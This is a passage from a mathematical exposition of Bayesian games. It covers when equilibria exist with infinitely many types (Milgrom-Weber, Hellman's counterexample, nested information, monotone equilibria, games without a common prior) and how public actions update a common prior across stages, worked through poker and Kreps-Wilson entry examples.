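Weak convergence makes the set of strategies compact, so every sequence has a convergent subsequence. But expected payoffs may not be continuous under it. If two players see the same number and both use the nth strategy, they always choose the same action. In the limit, each tosses a separate coin, and they choose the same action only half the time. If nature had drawn their numbers independently, they would have chosen the same action half the time both along the sequence and in the limit, so their expected payoffs would not have jumped.

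### Milgrom and Weber's theorem

Milgrom and Weber (1985), in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, found conditions under which a fixed-point argument proves that an equilibrium exists. They describe a player's behavior by a *distributional strategy*, a joint probability distribution over the player's types and actions that agrees with the prior on types. For a bidder, it is the joint distribution of valuations and bids that an observer would find over many auctions.

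Their existence theorem assumes that each player's actions form a compact metric space, such as a closed interval of bids, and that payoffs are continuous in the actions. It also requires the prior to satisfy *absolute continuity of information*. Suppose each player's type were drawn independently from that player's own distribution under the prior. Any set of type combinations with probability zero under these independent draws must also have probability zero under the prior. The condition always holds when type sets are finite or types are independent. It fails when two players see the same number drawn from a continuum, because the prior then puts all its probability on pairs of equal numbers, while two independent draws are equal with probability zero.

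Under this condition the prior has a density f relative to the independent draws. If μᵢ is player i's distributional strategy, player i expects

∫ uᵢ(a, t) f(t) μ₁(dt₁, da₁) ⋯ μₙ(dtₙ, daₙ).

In the proof, compact action sets make the set of distributional strategies compact, and lotteries make it convex. Each player's expected payoff is linear in their own strategy, so their best replies also form a convex set. The density turns the expected payoff into an average over independent draws. If payoffs are continuous in actions, this average changes continuously under weak convergence, which removes the jump in the digit example. A fixed-point theorem for infinite-dimensional sets then gives an ex ante equilibrium.

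Milgrom and Weber needed a notion of closeness between types. Balder (1988), in *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information*, removed this requirement by defining weak convergence directly for *behavioral strategies*, which assign each type a lottery over actions, but he still needed the condition on the prior.

### Games with a common prior and no equilibrium

Simon gave the first example of a Bayesian game without an equilibrium in *Games of Incomplete Information, Ergodic Theory, and the Measurability of Equilibria* (2003). The game has three players, finitely many actions and a common prior over infinite sequences of zeros and ones. Each type considers only finitely many states possible. The game has non-measurable Bayesian equilibria but no measurable ones, and therefore no exact ex ante equilibrium. According to a footnote in *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate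 Equilibria*, a later version of Hellman's work, Simon told Hellman that the game does have approximate equilibria, with an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε.

Hellman's own game has two players, Red and Green, who each choose U or D. Nature picks red or green with equal probability and draws an infinite sequence whose entries are 1 or −1 with equal probability. The player whose color is picked sees the whole sequence, and the other player sees all of it except the first entry. Neither player sees the color. A player who sees the sequence y therefore gives probability 1/2 to y being the whole sequence, and 1/4 to each of the two sequences that have one more entry in front of y.

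A player earns something only if the color is their own, so each type can choose as if it had seen everything. The opponent is then the type that sees the same sequence without its first entry. The payoffs are:

| First entry and own action | Opponent chooses U | Opponent chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **1, choose U** | 1 | 0 |
| **1, choose D** | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **−1, choose U** | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **−1, choose D** | 1 | 0 |

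A player wants to do the same as the opponent if the first entry of the player's type is 1, and the opposite if it is −1. The opponent faces the same problem with the next type down, and so on forever.

Suppose a Bayesian equilibrium exists. If the opponent chooses U with probability q, a type with first entry 1 is indifferent only at q = 0.3, and a type with first entry −1 only at q = 0.7. Since q cannot equal both, at least one of any two types that face the same opponent chooses a definite action, and so at least half of all types do. If the opponent chooses a definite action, q is 0 or 1, so both types that face it also choose definite actions. A result in ergodic theory, the study of how repeated transformations mix a space, implies that a set of types with this property has probability 0 or 1. The set of types that choose a definite action has probability at least 1/2, so almost every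 type chooses one.

Reversing the sign of such a type's thousandth entry reverses the type's action. The opponent a thousand steps down the chain does not see that entry, so its action stays the same, but exactly one step in between changes from imitating to opposing, or the reverse. The same happens for any entry, however far along. But if a strategy is measurable, some finite number of entries is enough to predict the actions of, say, 90 percent of types. Reversing a later entry changes the action but not the prediction, so the prediction can be right for at most half of the types, a contradiction that rules out an equilibrium.

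Hellman proves that the game does not even have a Bayesian ε-equilibrium when ε is small enough, using techniques that Yehuda Levy developed for another class of games. The result still holds after small changes to the payoffs or the beliefs.

The game has approximate ex ante equilibria. In one, every type whose sequence starts with twenty 1s chooses U. Any other type can find the first run of twenty 1s in its sequence, where it knows the action, and work back one entry at a time to its own best reply. Only the types that start with such a run may have chosen badly, and they make up about one in a million. Longer runs make the average loss as small as we like, but some types could always gain 0.3 if the color is their own. Jacobovic and Solan also cite Hellman's game as evidence that approximate ex ante equilibria need not be approximate Bayesian equilibria.

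They report that Simon later found games, first with three players and then with two, that have no ex ante ε-equilibrium for small ε. Every Bayesian ε-equilibrium is also an ex ante ε-equilibrium, so these games have no Bayesian ε-equilibrium for small ε either.

| Game | Exact equilibrium of either kind | Bayesian ε-equilibrium, small ε | Ex ante ε-equilibrium, small ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 2003 | No | Yes | Yes |
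| Hellman | No | No | Yes |
| Simon's later games | No | No | No |

The difficulty with infinite sequences has a counterpart in finite games. Suppose the chain in Hellman's game ended after a thousand entries with a type whose best action did not depend on anyone else. The game would be finite and would have an equilibrium, but each type's action would depend as much on the last entry as on the first, so a player who misread a single entry would choose the wrong action. The continuum game has no equilibrium because this dependence continues through infinitely many entries.

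### Joining the equilibria of separate components

In both Simon's and Hellman's original games, the states fall into *common-knowledge components*. The players always have common knowledge of which component they are in, and each component contains only countably many states. Every component has an equilibrium on its own. The difficulty is choosing an equilibrium for each of the uncountably many components so that the combined strategies are measurable.

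Hellman and Levy's *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States* identifies when this is always possible. It considers games with finitely many actions in which each type gives positive probability to at most countably many states, including the actual one. The events that can be common knowledge must be *separable*, meaning that a countable list of them generates all the others. Jacobovic and Solan describe this condition as the existence of a well-behaved function that takes a different value on each component. The players can then treat that value as a commonly known label and play an equilibrium that depends measurably on it.

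If two players see the same number from a continuum and nothing else, the number labels their component, so an equilibrium exists even though Milgrom and Weber's condition fails. Hellman's game has no such label. Two sequences belong to the same component if they can be made equal by deleting entries at the start, while keeping track of the colors. Any measurable event made up of whole components has probability 0 or 1, so no list of such events can distinguish the components.

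The condition concerns only what the players know, not their payoffs. If it fails, there are beliefs and payoffs with the same common-knowledge structure for which no equilibrium exists. With other payoffs, an equilibrium may still exist. For example, if everyone always gets zero, any strategies form an equilibrium. In *The Banach–Tarski paradox and Bayesian games*, Simon states that all zero-sum Bayesian games have equilibria. In *Equilibrium Existence in Games With a Concave Bayesian Potential*, Einy and Haimanko (2019) prove existence without any condition on information when the action sets are compact and convex and the game has a continuous, concave *potential* in every state. A potential is a single function that tracks every player's gain from changing action, so the players in effect maximize the same thing.

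Without separability, a game can also have a common prior over all the states but none within any component. Hellman and Levy discuss an example of this that goes back to Simon. It can happen when each type considers two states equally likely and these pairs link the states of a component in an endless chain. A prior for the component would have to give all of its infinitely many states the same probability, which is impossible. They also construct a related case where the players cannot agree on a trade ex ante but would agree on one at the interim stage. Neither problem can occur when the common-knowledge events are separable.

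### When players can be ranked by what they know

Jacobovic and Solan study *nested information*, where player 1 knows everything that player 2 knows, player 2 knows everything that player 3 knows, and so on. One of their examples is a craftsman with apprentices. When there are finitely many actions and possible payoffs, they prove that a Bayesian ε-equilibrium exists for every positive ε. When action sets are compact and payoffs are continuous in actions and have finite expected size, they prove that an ex ante ε-equilibrium exists for every positive ε.

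If the players can be ranked by how much they know, only finitely many levels of beliefs about beliefs matter. When player 1 knows more than player 2, player 1 already knows what player 2 believes about the payoffs and about player 1's information, so further levels add nothing new. The proof uses this to replace a continuum of beliefs with a finite number. It first rounds player 1's belief about the payoffs to the nearest of finitely many distributions, then does the same for player 2's joint belief about the payoffs and player 1's rounded belief. With more players, it continues down the ranking. If the players use only this rounded information, the game is finite and has an exact Bayesian equilibrium.

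If the players use the same strategies in the original game, no type can gain more than δM|A| by deviating, where δ is the rounding error, M is the largest payoff in absolute value and |A| is the number of action combinations. For example, if M is at most 1 and there are four combinations, rounding to within 0.001 limits the gain to 0.004. With small changes, the proof also works when the players have different priors.

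It remains open whether nested information guarantees an exact equilibrium. Jacobovic and Solan do not know the answer even for a simple case with finitely many actions, where players 1 and 2 see a number between 0 and 1 and player 3 sees nothing. Taking the limit of ever better approximate equilibria may not work, because players 1 and 2 may be using the digits of the number to coordinate, as in the example above, and in the limit this becomes a correlation that separate strategies cannot reproduce. For two players, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White had already proved that an exact ex ante equilibrium exists. Games with several stages raise further problems even if information is nested at every stage.

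### Higher types, higher actions

Economists usually want an equilibrium with more specific properties. In an auction, for example, they expect bidders with higher valuations to bid more, and each bidder to choose a single bid rather than randomize. Athey (2001) proved that such *monotone* equilibria exist when types are numbers, no single type has positive probability, and the *single-crossing condition* holds. This condition requires that if the other players use increasing strategies and a type gains from choosing a higher action over a lower one, every higher type of that player also gains from it.

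The condition makes the space of strategies much smaller. With three possible bids, an increasing strategy is described by two cutoffs, where the bidder moves from the lowest bid to the middle one and then to the highest. One can therefore apply the fixed-point argument to a finite list of cutoffs, however many types there are. For a continuum of actions, Athey takes a limit of equilibria with finitely many actions. Increasing strategies cannot alternate ever faster like those in the digit example, so the limit is also an increasing strategy and not a lottery.

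David McAdams extended the result in 2003 to types and actions with several dimensions, such as bids for several objects. Philip Reny generalized it further in 2011 by showing that when monotone best replies exist, they form a *contractible* set, one that can shrink continuously to a point. Contractible sets need not be convex, but a fixed-point theorem for them serves the same purpose.

These results do not guarantee that equilibrium behavior is sensible. He, Sun and Xu (2026), in *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection*, describe an auction in which the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Bidder 1's valuation lies between 0 and 5, bidder 2's lies between 7 and 8, and bids are whole numbers from 0 to 8. In one equilibrium, bidder 1 always bids 5 and bidder 2 always bids 6. Both strategies are monotone because the bids never vary. But bidder 1 risks paying more than the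 object is worth to them, and bidding 0 instead would never be worse and would sometimes be better.

He and colleagues construct a game that satisfies the conditions of Athey, McAdams and Reny but has no monotone equilibrium without such *weakly dominated* actions. They show that one exists under stronger conditions. The advantage of a higher action must grow with the player's type, and if actions have several dimensions, raising an action in one dimension must make raising it in another more worthwhile. The resulting equilibrium also withstands small mistakes by the other players. They also prove results for first-price auctions, all-pay auctions and price competition between firms, where payoffs can jump.

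Su and Xu (2026) take a different approach in *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium*, which gives both existence and uniqueness. They assume that each player's payoff curves downward strongly enough in the player's own action. If rivals have only a weak effect on the best choice, any change in their strategies produces a smaller change in the best reply. Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that there is exactly one equilibrium and that repeated best replies converge to it.

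### When payoffs jump

Milgrom and Weber's continuity assumption excludes many auctions, because a tiny increase in a bid can turn a loss into a win. If a bidder values the object at 10, knows a rival will bid 5, and a coin toss decides ties, the bidder wants to bid slightly more than 5. No such bid is the smallest, so the bidder has no best reply.

Other jumps in payoffs still leave a player with a best reply. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games Without Common Priors* (Kojevnikov and Song, 2026) describes a public project that goes ahead only if total contributions reach a threshold. A contributor's payoff jumps at the threshold, but giving exactly enough to reach it secures the project, so a best reply exists. The payoff is *upper semicontinuous*, which means that it never drops suddenly when a sequence of actions reaches its limit.

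That property guarantees a best reply to fixed strategies of the others, but an equilibrium requires more. In 2018, Oriol Carbonell-Nicolau and Richard McLean added a condition called *uniform payoff security*. For any strategy, a player must have an alternative that does almost as well even if the other players' actions shift slightly. The same alternative must work for all types and all actions of the others. Together with upper semicontinuity and absolute continuity of information, uniform payoff security guarantees an equilibrium. *Carathéodory-Type Selection and Random Fixed Point Theorems for Discontinuous Correspondences* (Bhowmik and Yannelis, 2025) extends fixed-point methods to preferences that are discontinuous in other ways.

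### Existence with inconsistent beliefs

Most results for infinitely many types assume a common prior. Kojevnikov and Song start instead from the belief of each type. They replace absolute continuity of information with *absolute continuity of beliefs*, which requires a single distribution ν that draws the types independently. The belief of each type tᵢ must have a density fᵢ(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) relative to the marginal of ν over everything player i does not know, so the type assigns probability zero to any event about these unknowns that has probability zero under ν. No player needs to hold ν as a belief. If the beliefs do come from a common prior, the condition is equivalent to Milgrom and Weber's, apart from technicalities about probability-zero sets.

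The proof uses a *surrogate game* in which ν is the common prior. To compensate for the wrong beliefs, it changes the payoffs from uᵢ to uᵢfᵢ. A type's expected payoff is then the same as in the original game, because

∫ uᵢ fᵢ dν₋ᵢ = ∫ uᵢ dηᵢ(tᵢ),

where ν₋ᵢ is the part of ν that excludes player i's type and ηᵢ(tᵢ) is the actual belief of type tᵢ.

In the inconsistent H/L example, ν can give each of the four combinations of types probability 1/4. Both players in the surrogate game then think a match has probability 1/2. In the original game, player 1 thinks it has probability 0.8, so the surrogate game multiplies player 1's payoffs by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 when the types match and by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 when they differ. Player 2's beliefs already agree with ν, so player 2's payoffs do not change. The surrogate game has a common prior, but each type ranks its strategies as before.

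Since ν draws the types independently, the surrogate game satisfies absolute continuity of information. If the action sets are compact, and the original payoffs are continuous in actions and bounded for each type, Balder's theorem gives an ex ante equilibrium of the surrogate game. Types to which ν gives total probability zero may choose suboptimally, so Kojevnikov and Song replace their choices with best replies. This does not affect anyone else, because every type of every other player also gives them probability zero. Every type then chooses optimally, so the strategies form a Bayesian equilibrium of the original game.

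This last step matters more when there is no common prior, because the players may then disagree about which types have probability zero. Kojevnikov and Song therefore require every type to choose optimally, whereas a theorist who assumes a common prior may be content to ignore types of probability zero. They also prove that, under their assumptions, the Bayesian equilibria are exactly the strategies that are ex ante equilibria of the surrogate game for every admissible ν.

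Their main example has two players whose types can be any real numbers. Player i with type tᵢ believes that the other player's type follows a normal distribution with mean r tᵢ and variance σᵢ², where r is between 0 and 1. An unobserved quantity also affects payoffs, and both players believe it has a standard normal distribution independent of the types. If both variances equal σ², the beliefs come from a common prior in which both types have variance σ²/(1 − r²) and correlation r.

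Kojevnikov and Song show by taking logarithms that there is no common prior if the variances differ. If a common prior existed, its density would equal player 1's belief times a function of t₁ alone, and also player 2's belief times a function of t₂ alone. The difference between the logarithms of the two beliefs would then be a function of t₁ plus a function of t₂, so its mixed derivative with respect to t₁ and t₂ would be zero. That derivative is r/σ₂² − r/σ₁², up to sign, which is zero only if the variances are equal.

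This is a continuous version of the odds-ratio test. Comparing types 0 and 1 of each player gives player i an odds ratio of exp(r/σᵢ²). With r = 1/2, σ₁² = 1 and σ₂² = 2, the ratios are about 1.65 and 1.28, so the beliefs are inconsistent. But these normal distributions all have a density relative to the standard normal distribution, so we can take ν to be the distribution under which the types and the unobserved quantity are independent standard normals. Any game with these beliefs and suitable payoffs and actions therefore has a Bayesian equilibrium.

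In another example they find the form of the equilibrium directly. Each of two players can pay a private cost to provide something worth 1 to both. Each believes that the other's cost follows a normal distribution centered on their own cost and cut off at the ends of the possible range. The variances both exceed 1/4 but differ, so the beliefs are inconsistent. In equilibrium, each player contributes if their cost is below a cutoff, which equals the probability that the other player will not contribute when their own cost is at the cutoff. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a pair of cutoffs satisfying this condition for both players.

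Absolute continuity of beliefs always holds with countably many types, because ν can give each of them positive probability. It can fail with uncountably many. If all players see the same number from a continuum, each type is certain of the others' number, and ν would have to give every number positive probability, which no distribution can do. Hellman's game fails the condition for a similar reason. Kojevnikov and Song discuss a version by Amanda Friedenberg and Martin Meier that has no Bayesian equilibrium even on the universal type space of Mertens and Zamir, which represents every coherent hierarchy of beliefs.

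### What the common prior contributes

A common prior is neither necessary nor sufficient for an equilibrium. Simon's and Hellman's games have no equilibrium despite their common priors, and Kojevnikov and Song show that a game with Gaussian types can have an equilibrium without a common prior. Kojevnikov and Song's proof requires a distribution of independent types with respect to which every player's beliefs are absolutely continuous. A common prior supplies such a distribution only if it satisfies absolute continuity of information. Without such a distribution, an existence proof has to rely on some other feature of the game, such as separable common knowledge, nested information or a suitable ordering of types and actions.

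A common prior does give theorists a single distribution over which to average each player's payoffs, and agreement about which types they can neglect.

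## How does play in one stage produce the prior of the next?

When a Bayesian game has several stages, each player's actions give the others evidence about that player's type. If an incumbent cuts its price as soon as a rival enters, its costs may be low, or it may only want the next entrant to think they are. If all the players start from the same prior, see the same actions, and know how likely each type was to choose them, they can all revise the prior by the same calculation. The revised distribution is the common prior of the next stage.

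### The updating formula

In the simplest case, nature draws the types once and they never change. In the first stage all players act at the same time, and then everyone sees what everyone did. Write σᵢ(aᵢ | tᵢ) for the probability with which player i chooses action aᵢ when its type is tᵢ. The players randomize separately, so the types in the list t choose the actions in the list a with probability

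σ(a | t) = σ₁(a₁ | t₁) × ⋯ × σₙ(aₙ | tₙ).

The probability that nature draws t and the players then choose a is p(t) σ(a | t). Dividing this by the total probability of a gives the *public posterior*:

p(t | a) = p(t) σ(a | t) / Σ p(t′) σ(a | t′),

where the sum runs over all possible lists of types t′. Battigalli (2025), in *Multistage Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, presents this as the belief of an outside observer who knows the prior and the strategies and sees the actions, but has no private information.

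The same step works at every later stage. If h is the public history so far and the players now choose a, then

p(t | h, a) = p(t | h) σ(a | t, h) / Σ p(t′ | h) σ(a | t′, h).

The old posterior p(t | h) stands exactly where the prior stood in the first stage.

The formula's denominator, the probability of the observed move, must be above zero. Battigalli notes that a statistician may assume that every possible observation has positive probability, but in a game the observations are the players' own choices, and their strategies may rule some out. Bayes' rule does not determine what to believe after such a move.

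### Why the next stage has a common prior

The players know more than the outside observer, because each of them knows its own type. After the first stage, player i of type tᵢ gives the others' types t₋ᵢ the probability

p(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) σᵢ(aᵢ | tᵢ) σ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | t₋ᵢ) / Σ p(tᵢ, t′₋ᵢ) σᵢ(aᵢ | tᵢ) σ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | t′₋ᵢ),

where σ₋ᵢ is the product of the other players' probabilities and the sum runs over their possible types. Conditioning the public posterior on tᵢ gives the same expression, since the total probability of a cancels. So player i's new interim belief is the public posterior conditioned on player i's own type.

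The factor σᵢ(aᵢ | tᵢ) also cancels, because it appears in every term above and below the line. What remains is

p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ, a) = p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) σ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | t₋ᵢ) / Σ p(t′₋ᵢ | tᵢ) σ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | t′₋ᵢ).

A player learns about the others only from their actions, so its own strategy has no effect on its belief. This version of the formula also works for a player who has secretly departed from its strategy. If the player chose an action that only its other types were supposed to choose, the public posterior gives its true type probability zero, which makes conditioning on that type impossible. The player can still update its old belief from the others' actions.

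The *continuation game*, which is what remains after the first stage, is therefore also a Bayesian game. It has players, types, the plans of action still open to each player, and payoffs that depend on those plans and on the types. It also has a distribution p(t | a), from which each type's belief follows by conditioning. This distribution is common knowledge because the prior, the strategies and the actions are. The argument then repeats with p(t | a) in place of p(t).

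A small poker game shows how the public posterior and the players' beliefs fit together. Battigalli (2023), in *Multistage Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, deals one card to each of two players from a deck with only a jack, a queen and a king, so there are six equally likely deals. Player 1 then decides whether to bid. In equilibrium player 1 always bids with a king or a queen, and bids with a jack one time in three. After a bid, the public posterior is:

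| Player 1's card | Player 2 has the jack | Player 2 has the queen | Player 2 has the king |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jack** | – | 1/14 | 1/14 |
| **Queen** | 3/14 | – | 3/14 |
| **King** | 3/14 | 3/14 | – |

A spectator who sees the bid thinks player 1 has the jack with probability 1/7. Player 2, holding the queen, looks only at the middle column and puts that probability at (1/14) / (1/14 + 3/14) = 1/4. Player 1, holding the jack, looks only at the top row and still thinks player 2 is equally likely to have the queen or the king, because the bid reduced both probabilities in that row by the same factor, which cancels.

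### An entry game with two entrants

The one-stage entry game becomes more interesting if a second entrant is watching. This version follows Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*. The incumbent is strong with probability 1/5 and meets two entrants in turn. The second sees everything that happened to the first. Each entrant's decision leads to the following payoffs, and the incumbent adds up what it gets over the two stages:

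| | Entrant | Weak incumbent | Strong incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entrant stays out** | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Entrant enters, incumbent accommodates** | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |
| **Entrant enters, incumbent fights** | −1/2 | −1 | 0 |

Kreps and Wilson were responding to Reinhard Selten's *chain-store paradox*. One would expect a firm with branches in many towns to fight the first few entrants to frighten off the rest. But if everyone knows that the firm is weak, it will not fight the last entrant, because nobody is left to frighten. The last entrant therefore comes in whatever happened before, so fighting the second-last entrant achieves nothing either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. A little doubt about the firm's type is enough to invalidate this argument.

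In the two-stage equilibrium, the first entrant enters. A strong incumbent fights every entrant. A weak one fights the first entrant with probability 1/4 and accommodates the second. The second entrant enters if the incumbent accommodated the first, and stays out with probability 1/2 if it fought. The updating formula gives:

| | Fights the first entrant | Accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | 1/5 × 1 = 0.2 | 0 |
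| **Weak** | 4/5 × 1/4 = 0.2 | 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.6 |
| **Total** | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Posterior probability of strong** | 0.2 / 0.4 = 1/2 | 0 |

The second entrant therefore plays the one-stage entry game with a new prior, which is either 1/2 or 0. To confirm that nobody can do better, start from the end:

- In the last stage, a strong incumbent prefers fighting (0 against −1) and a weak one prefers accommodating (0 against −1).
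- After accommodation, the second entrant is sure that the incumbent is weak, so entering brings 1/2 and staying out brings 0.
- After a fight, entering brings 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × (−1/2) = 0. Staying out also brings 0, so the second entrant is willing to toss a coin.
- A weak incumbent that fights the first entrant loses 1 now and gains 2 half the time, for a total of −1 + 1/2 × 2 = 0. If it accommodates, it gets 0 now and 0 from the second entrant. It is indifferent, and so is willing to randomize.
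- A strong incumbent that fights gets 0 now and 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1 later. Accommodating would bring −1 now and a certain second entry, which it would fight for 0.
- The first entrant expects 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × (−1/2) = 0.1 from entering, which beats 0.

The weak incumbent must randomize. If it never fought, a fight would show that the incumbent was strong and the second entrant would stay out, so the weak incumbent could gain −1 + 2 = 1 by fighting. If it always fought, a fight would leave the posterior at 1/5 and the second entrant would come in anyway, so the weak incumbent would gain nothing by fighting. It will randomize only if the second entrant stays out half the time after a fight, and the second entrant will do that only if its belief that the incumbent is strong is 1/2. If x is the probability that the weak type fights, then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8x) = 1/2, so x = 1/4.

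If the second entrant could not see the first stage, the weak incumbent would accommodate both entrants, the strong one would fight both, and each would end with a total of 0. Being watched raises the strong incumbent's total to 1, but the weak one's stays at 0 because its possible gain from a reputation exactly offsets its loss from fighting. The first entrant is worse off, since it expects 0.1 instead of 0.3. The second entrant expects 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 either way, because what it learns from watching never makes staying out strictly better than entering.

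With more entrants, the effect soon becomes strong enough to deter entry. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, an entrant stays out when the probability of a strong incumbent exceeds (1/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of entrants still to move, including itself. With a prior of 1/5, the first of two entrants comes in because 1/5 is below 1/4, but the first of three stays out because 1/5 is above 1/8. If the first of three did enter, a weak incumbent would fight it with probability 3/4, so the total probability of a fight would be 0.8. Even with a prior of one in a thousand, any entrant with at least nine more to come after it stays out.

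### What happens if the players disagree at the start

The proof that the continuation game has a common prior used a common prior at the start. As with the oil firms that saw the same soil test, shared evidence does not usually make up for the lack of one. Recall the game where two players each have type H or L and a common prior gives each match probability 0.4 and each mismatch 0.1. Suppose player 1 chooses X with probability 3/4 if its type is H and 1/4 if it is L. After X, the posterior is:

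| | Player 2 has type H | Player 2 has type L |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 has type H** | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| **Player 1 has type L** | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Player 2 now gives a higher probability to player 1 having type H. It rises from 0.8 to about 0.92 if player 2 has type H, and from 0.2 to about 0.43 if player 2 has type L. But the odds ratio, which must be the same for both players if a common prior exists, is still 16. Updating on player 1's action multiplies each row of the table by a number, and updating on player 2's action multiplies each column by a number, neither of which changes the odds ratio.

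In the inconsistent version of this game, where the ratios are 16 and 1, both types of player 2 start with even odds on H. After X, both give H odds of 3 to 1, so player 2's ratio is still 1 and player 1's is still 16. The players can keep updating correctly on the same public actions and never arrive at a common prior, unless an action rules out a type. If only type H ever chose X, then after X player 1 would have one possible type left, and player 1's belief about player 2 would serve as a common prior.

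Players without a common prior can still look for best replies, as they can in a one-stage game, and Battigalli defines multistage Bayesian games without requiring a common prior. But without one, no single distribution passes from stage to stage.

### Why the strategies must be known

An observer can learn from a fight with the first entrant only by assuming something about how weak incumbents behave. An observer who thinks weak incumbents fight one time in four moves from the prior of 1/5 to 1/2. One who thinks they never fight moves to 1, and one who thinks they always fight stays at 1/5. Two observers with the same prior can therefore see the same fight and reach different beliefs, and the rules of probability do not determine which is right.

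Equilibrium fills this gap by assuming that the players expect the strategies that the others in fact use, and in the standard analysis this is common knowledge. The assumption makes beliefs and strategies depend on each other. The second entrant's belief depends on how often the weak incumbent fights, which depends on how the second entrant will react. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, identify this circularity as the main obstacle to computing equilibria when actions reveal private information. If beliefs did not depend on strategies, one could work out the beliefs first and then solve the game backwards. In the entry game, we had to solve for both together.

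### Private histories as types

Suppose now that the second entrant does not see the first stage but receives a private report of it, which is correct with probability 0.9. The public history contains nothing about the incumbent's response, so the public posterior stays at 1/5. But the second entrant does not believe 1/5. If the incumbent follows the same strategy as before, the second entrant's belief after a report of a fight is

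0.2 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43,

and after a report of accommodation it is 0.02 / 0.58 ≈ 0.03. Conditioning the public posterior on the entrant's original type cannot produce either number, because the entrant had only one original type.

The remedy is to let types grow. A player's type at the second stage consists of its original type together with everything it alone has seen or done since. The second entrant now has two types, one for each report, and the incumbent's type includes what it actually did. The common prior of the second stage covers six combinations:

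| | Report of a fight | Report of accommodation |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong, fought** | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| **Weak, fought** | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| **Weak, accommodated** | 0.06 | 0.54 |

Each player's belief again follows by conditioning on the player's own enlarged type. An incumbent that fought assigns probability 0.9 to the second entrant having heard of the fight. In general, if q(s | t, a) is the probability that the players receive private signals s given types t and actions a, the distribution over enlarged types is p(t) σ(a | t) q(s | t, a), conditioned on whatever is public. This distribution is common knowledge as long as q is, so the players still have a common prior after private observations, although only the second entrant knows what it believes.

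The noise also means that the old strategies are no longer an equilibrium. The second entrant's belief is below 1/2 after either report, so it always enters, and a weak incumbent no longer has a reason to fight. Fighting could deter an entrant only under different strategies.

Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, describes a general model of this kind, in which each player receives a signal after every stage and chooses its next action based on its own past signals and actions. In a model this general, private histories grow longer at every stage, and the number of types grows with them. Ouyang and colleagues identify this growth as the reason methods for games with symmetric information do not carry over directly.

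Types can also differ only in what they know, as in Rubinstein's e-mail game. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the observation that a reputation can matter even if every entrant knows that the incumbent is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. A weak incumbent may then fight one entrant to keep up its reputation with the others, so even an entrant who knows it is weak expects a fight and stays out.

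### Independent types stay independent

If types are independent under the prior, p(t) is a product with one factor for each player, and so is σ(a | t). Their product also has one factor for each player, so the posterior is

p(t | a) = p₁(t₁ | a₁) × ⋯ × pₙ(tₙ | aₙ).

The players' types remain independent after any public history. Each player's reputation depends only on its own actions, though what those actions reveal may depend on what the others did earlier. Every type of player i has the same belief about the other players. Ouyang and colleagues prove a version in which each player's private state can change over time, provided that the states change separately and everyone sees a separate noisy observation of each. They add that the result holds even for a player who abandons its equilibrium strategy, because its belief about the others depends only on public information.

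Kreps and Wilson use this property when they make the uncertainty two-sided. One incumbent repeatedly faces the same entrant, which may be a strong type that prefers to enter even if the incumbent fights. The two firms' payoffs are independent, so two probabilities summarize the beliefs at each stage, one that the incumbent is strong and one that the entrant is strong. They look for an equilibrium in which strong types never give in, so a firm that gives in reveals that it is weak. Until that happens, each weak firm holds out with high probability, hoping the other will give in first, much as in a game of chicken.

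Independent types can become correlated if the public sees only a combination of the players' actions. Suppose that two players have independent types, each H or L with equal probability, and that type H contributes to a project while type L does not. If the public learns only that exactly one player contributed, the posterior puts probability 1/2 on HL and 1/2 on LH. The types are now perfectly negatively correlated, although the continuation game still has a common prior.

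### Posteriors average back to the prior

Whatever the strategies are, there is one limit on what play can do to beliefs. Weight each possible posterior by the probability of the actions that lead to it, and add them up:

Σ P(a) p(t | a) = Σ p(t) σ(a | t) = p(t),

where P(a) is the total probability of a and the sums run over all lists of actions. The total probability cancels the denominator of the posterior, and the probabilities σ(a | t) add up to 1. In the entry game, 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 0 = 1/5. A sequence of beliefs with this property is a *martingale*.

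No strategy can raise the posterior belief that the incumbent is strong to 1/2 or more with a probability above 0.4, because the average posterior would then exceed 1/5. In equilibrium, this happens with probability exactly 0.4.

The average is what someone who does not know the incumbent's type expects the posterior to be. A strong incumbent knows that it will fight and that the posterior will rise to 1/2. A weak one expects an average posterior of 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. Weighting these expectations by the prior gives 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1/8 = 1/5 again. So a strong incumbent can expect its reputation to improve only if a weak one expects its own to decline.

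Averaging also limits how much beliefs can move over a long game. The posterior probability of a given type is not expected to rise or fall in any stage, so the expected square of its change equals the expected increase in its square. Renault adds up these expected squared changes over all stages and finds that the total can never exceed p(1 − p), where p is the prior probability of the type. For the strong incumbent this limit is 0.16. The response to the first entrant accounts for 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06 of it, and the response to the second accounts for another 0.05. In a game with thousands of stages, the players can therefore learn very little about each other's types in most stages.

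### Splitting a prior

The averaging property is the only restriction that Bayes' rule imposes. Choose any finite list of posteriors p₁, p₂, … and any probabilities λ₁, λ₂, … such that the weighted average of the posteriors is the prior. Then a player can produce exactly these posteriors by sending signal s with probability

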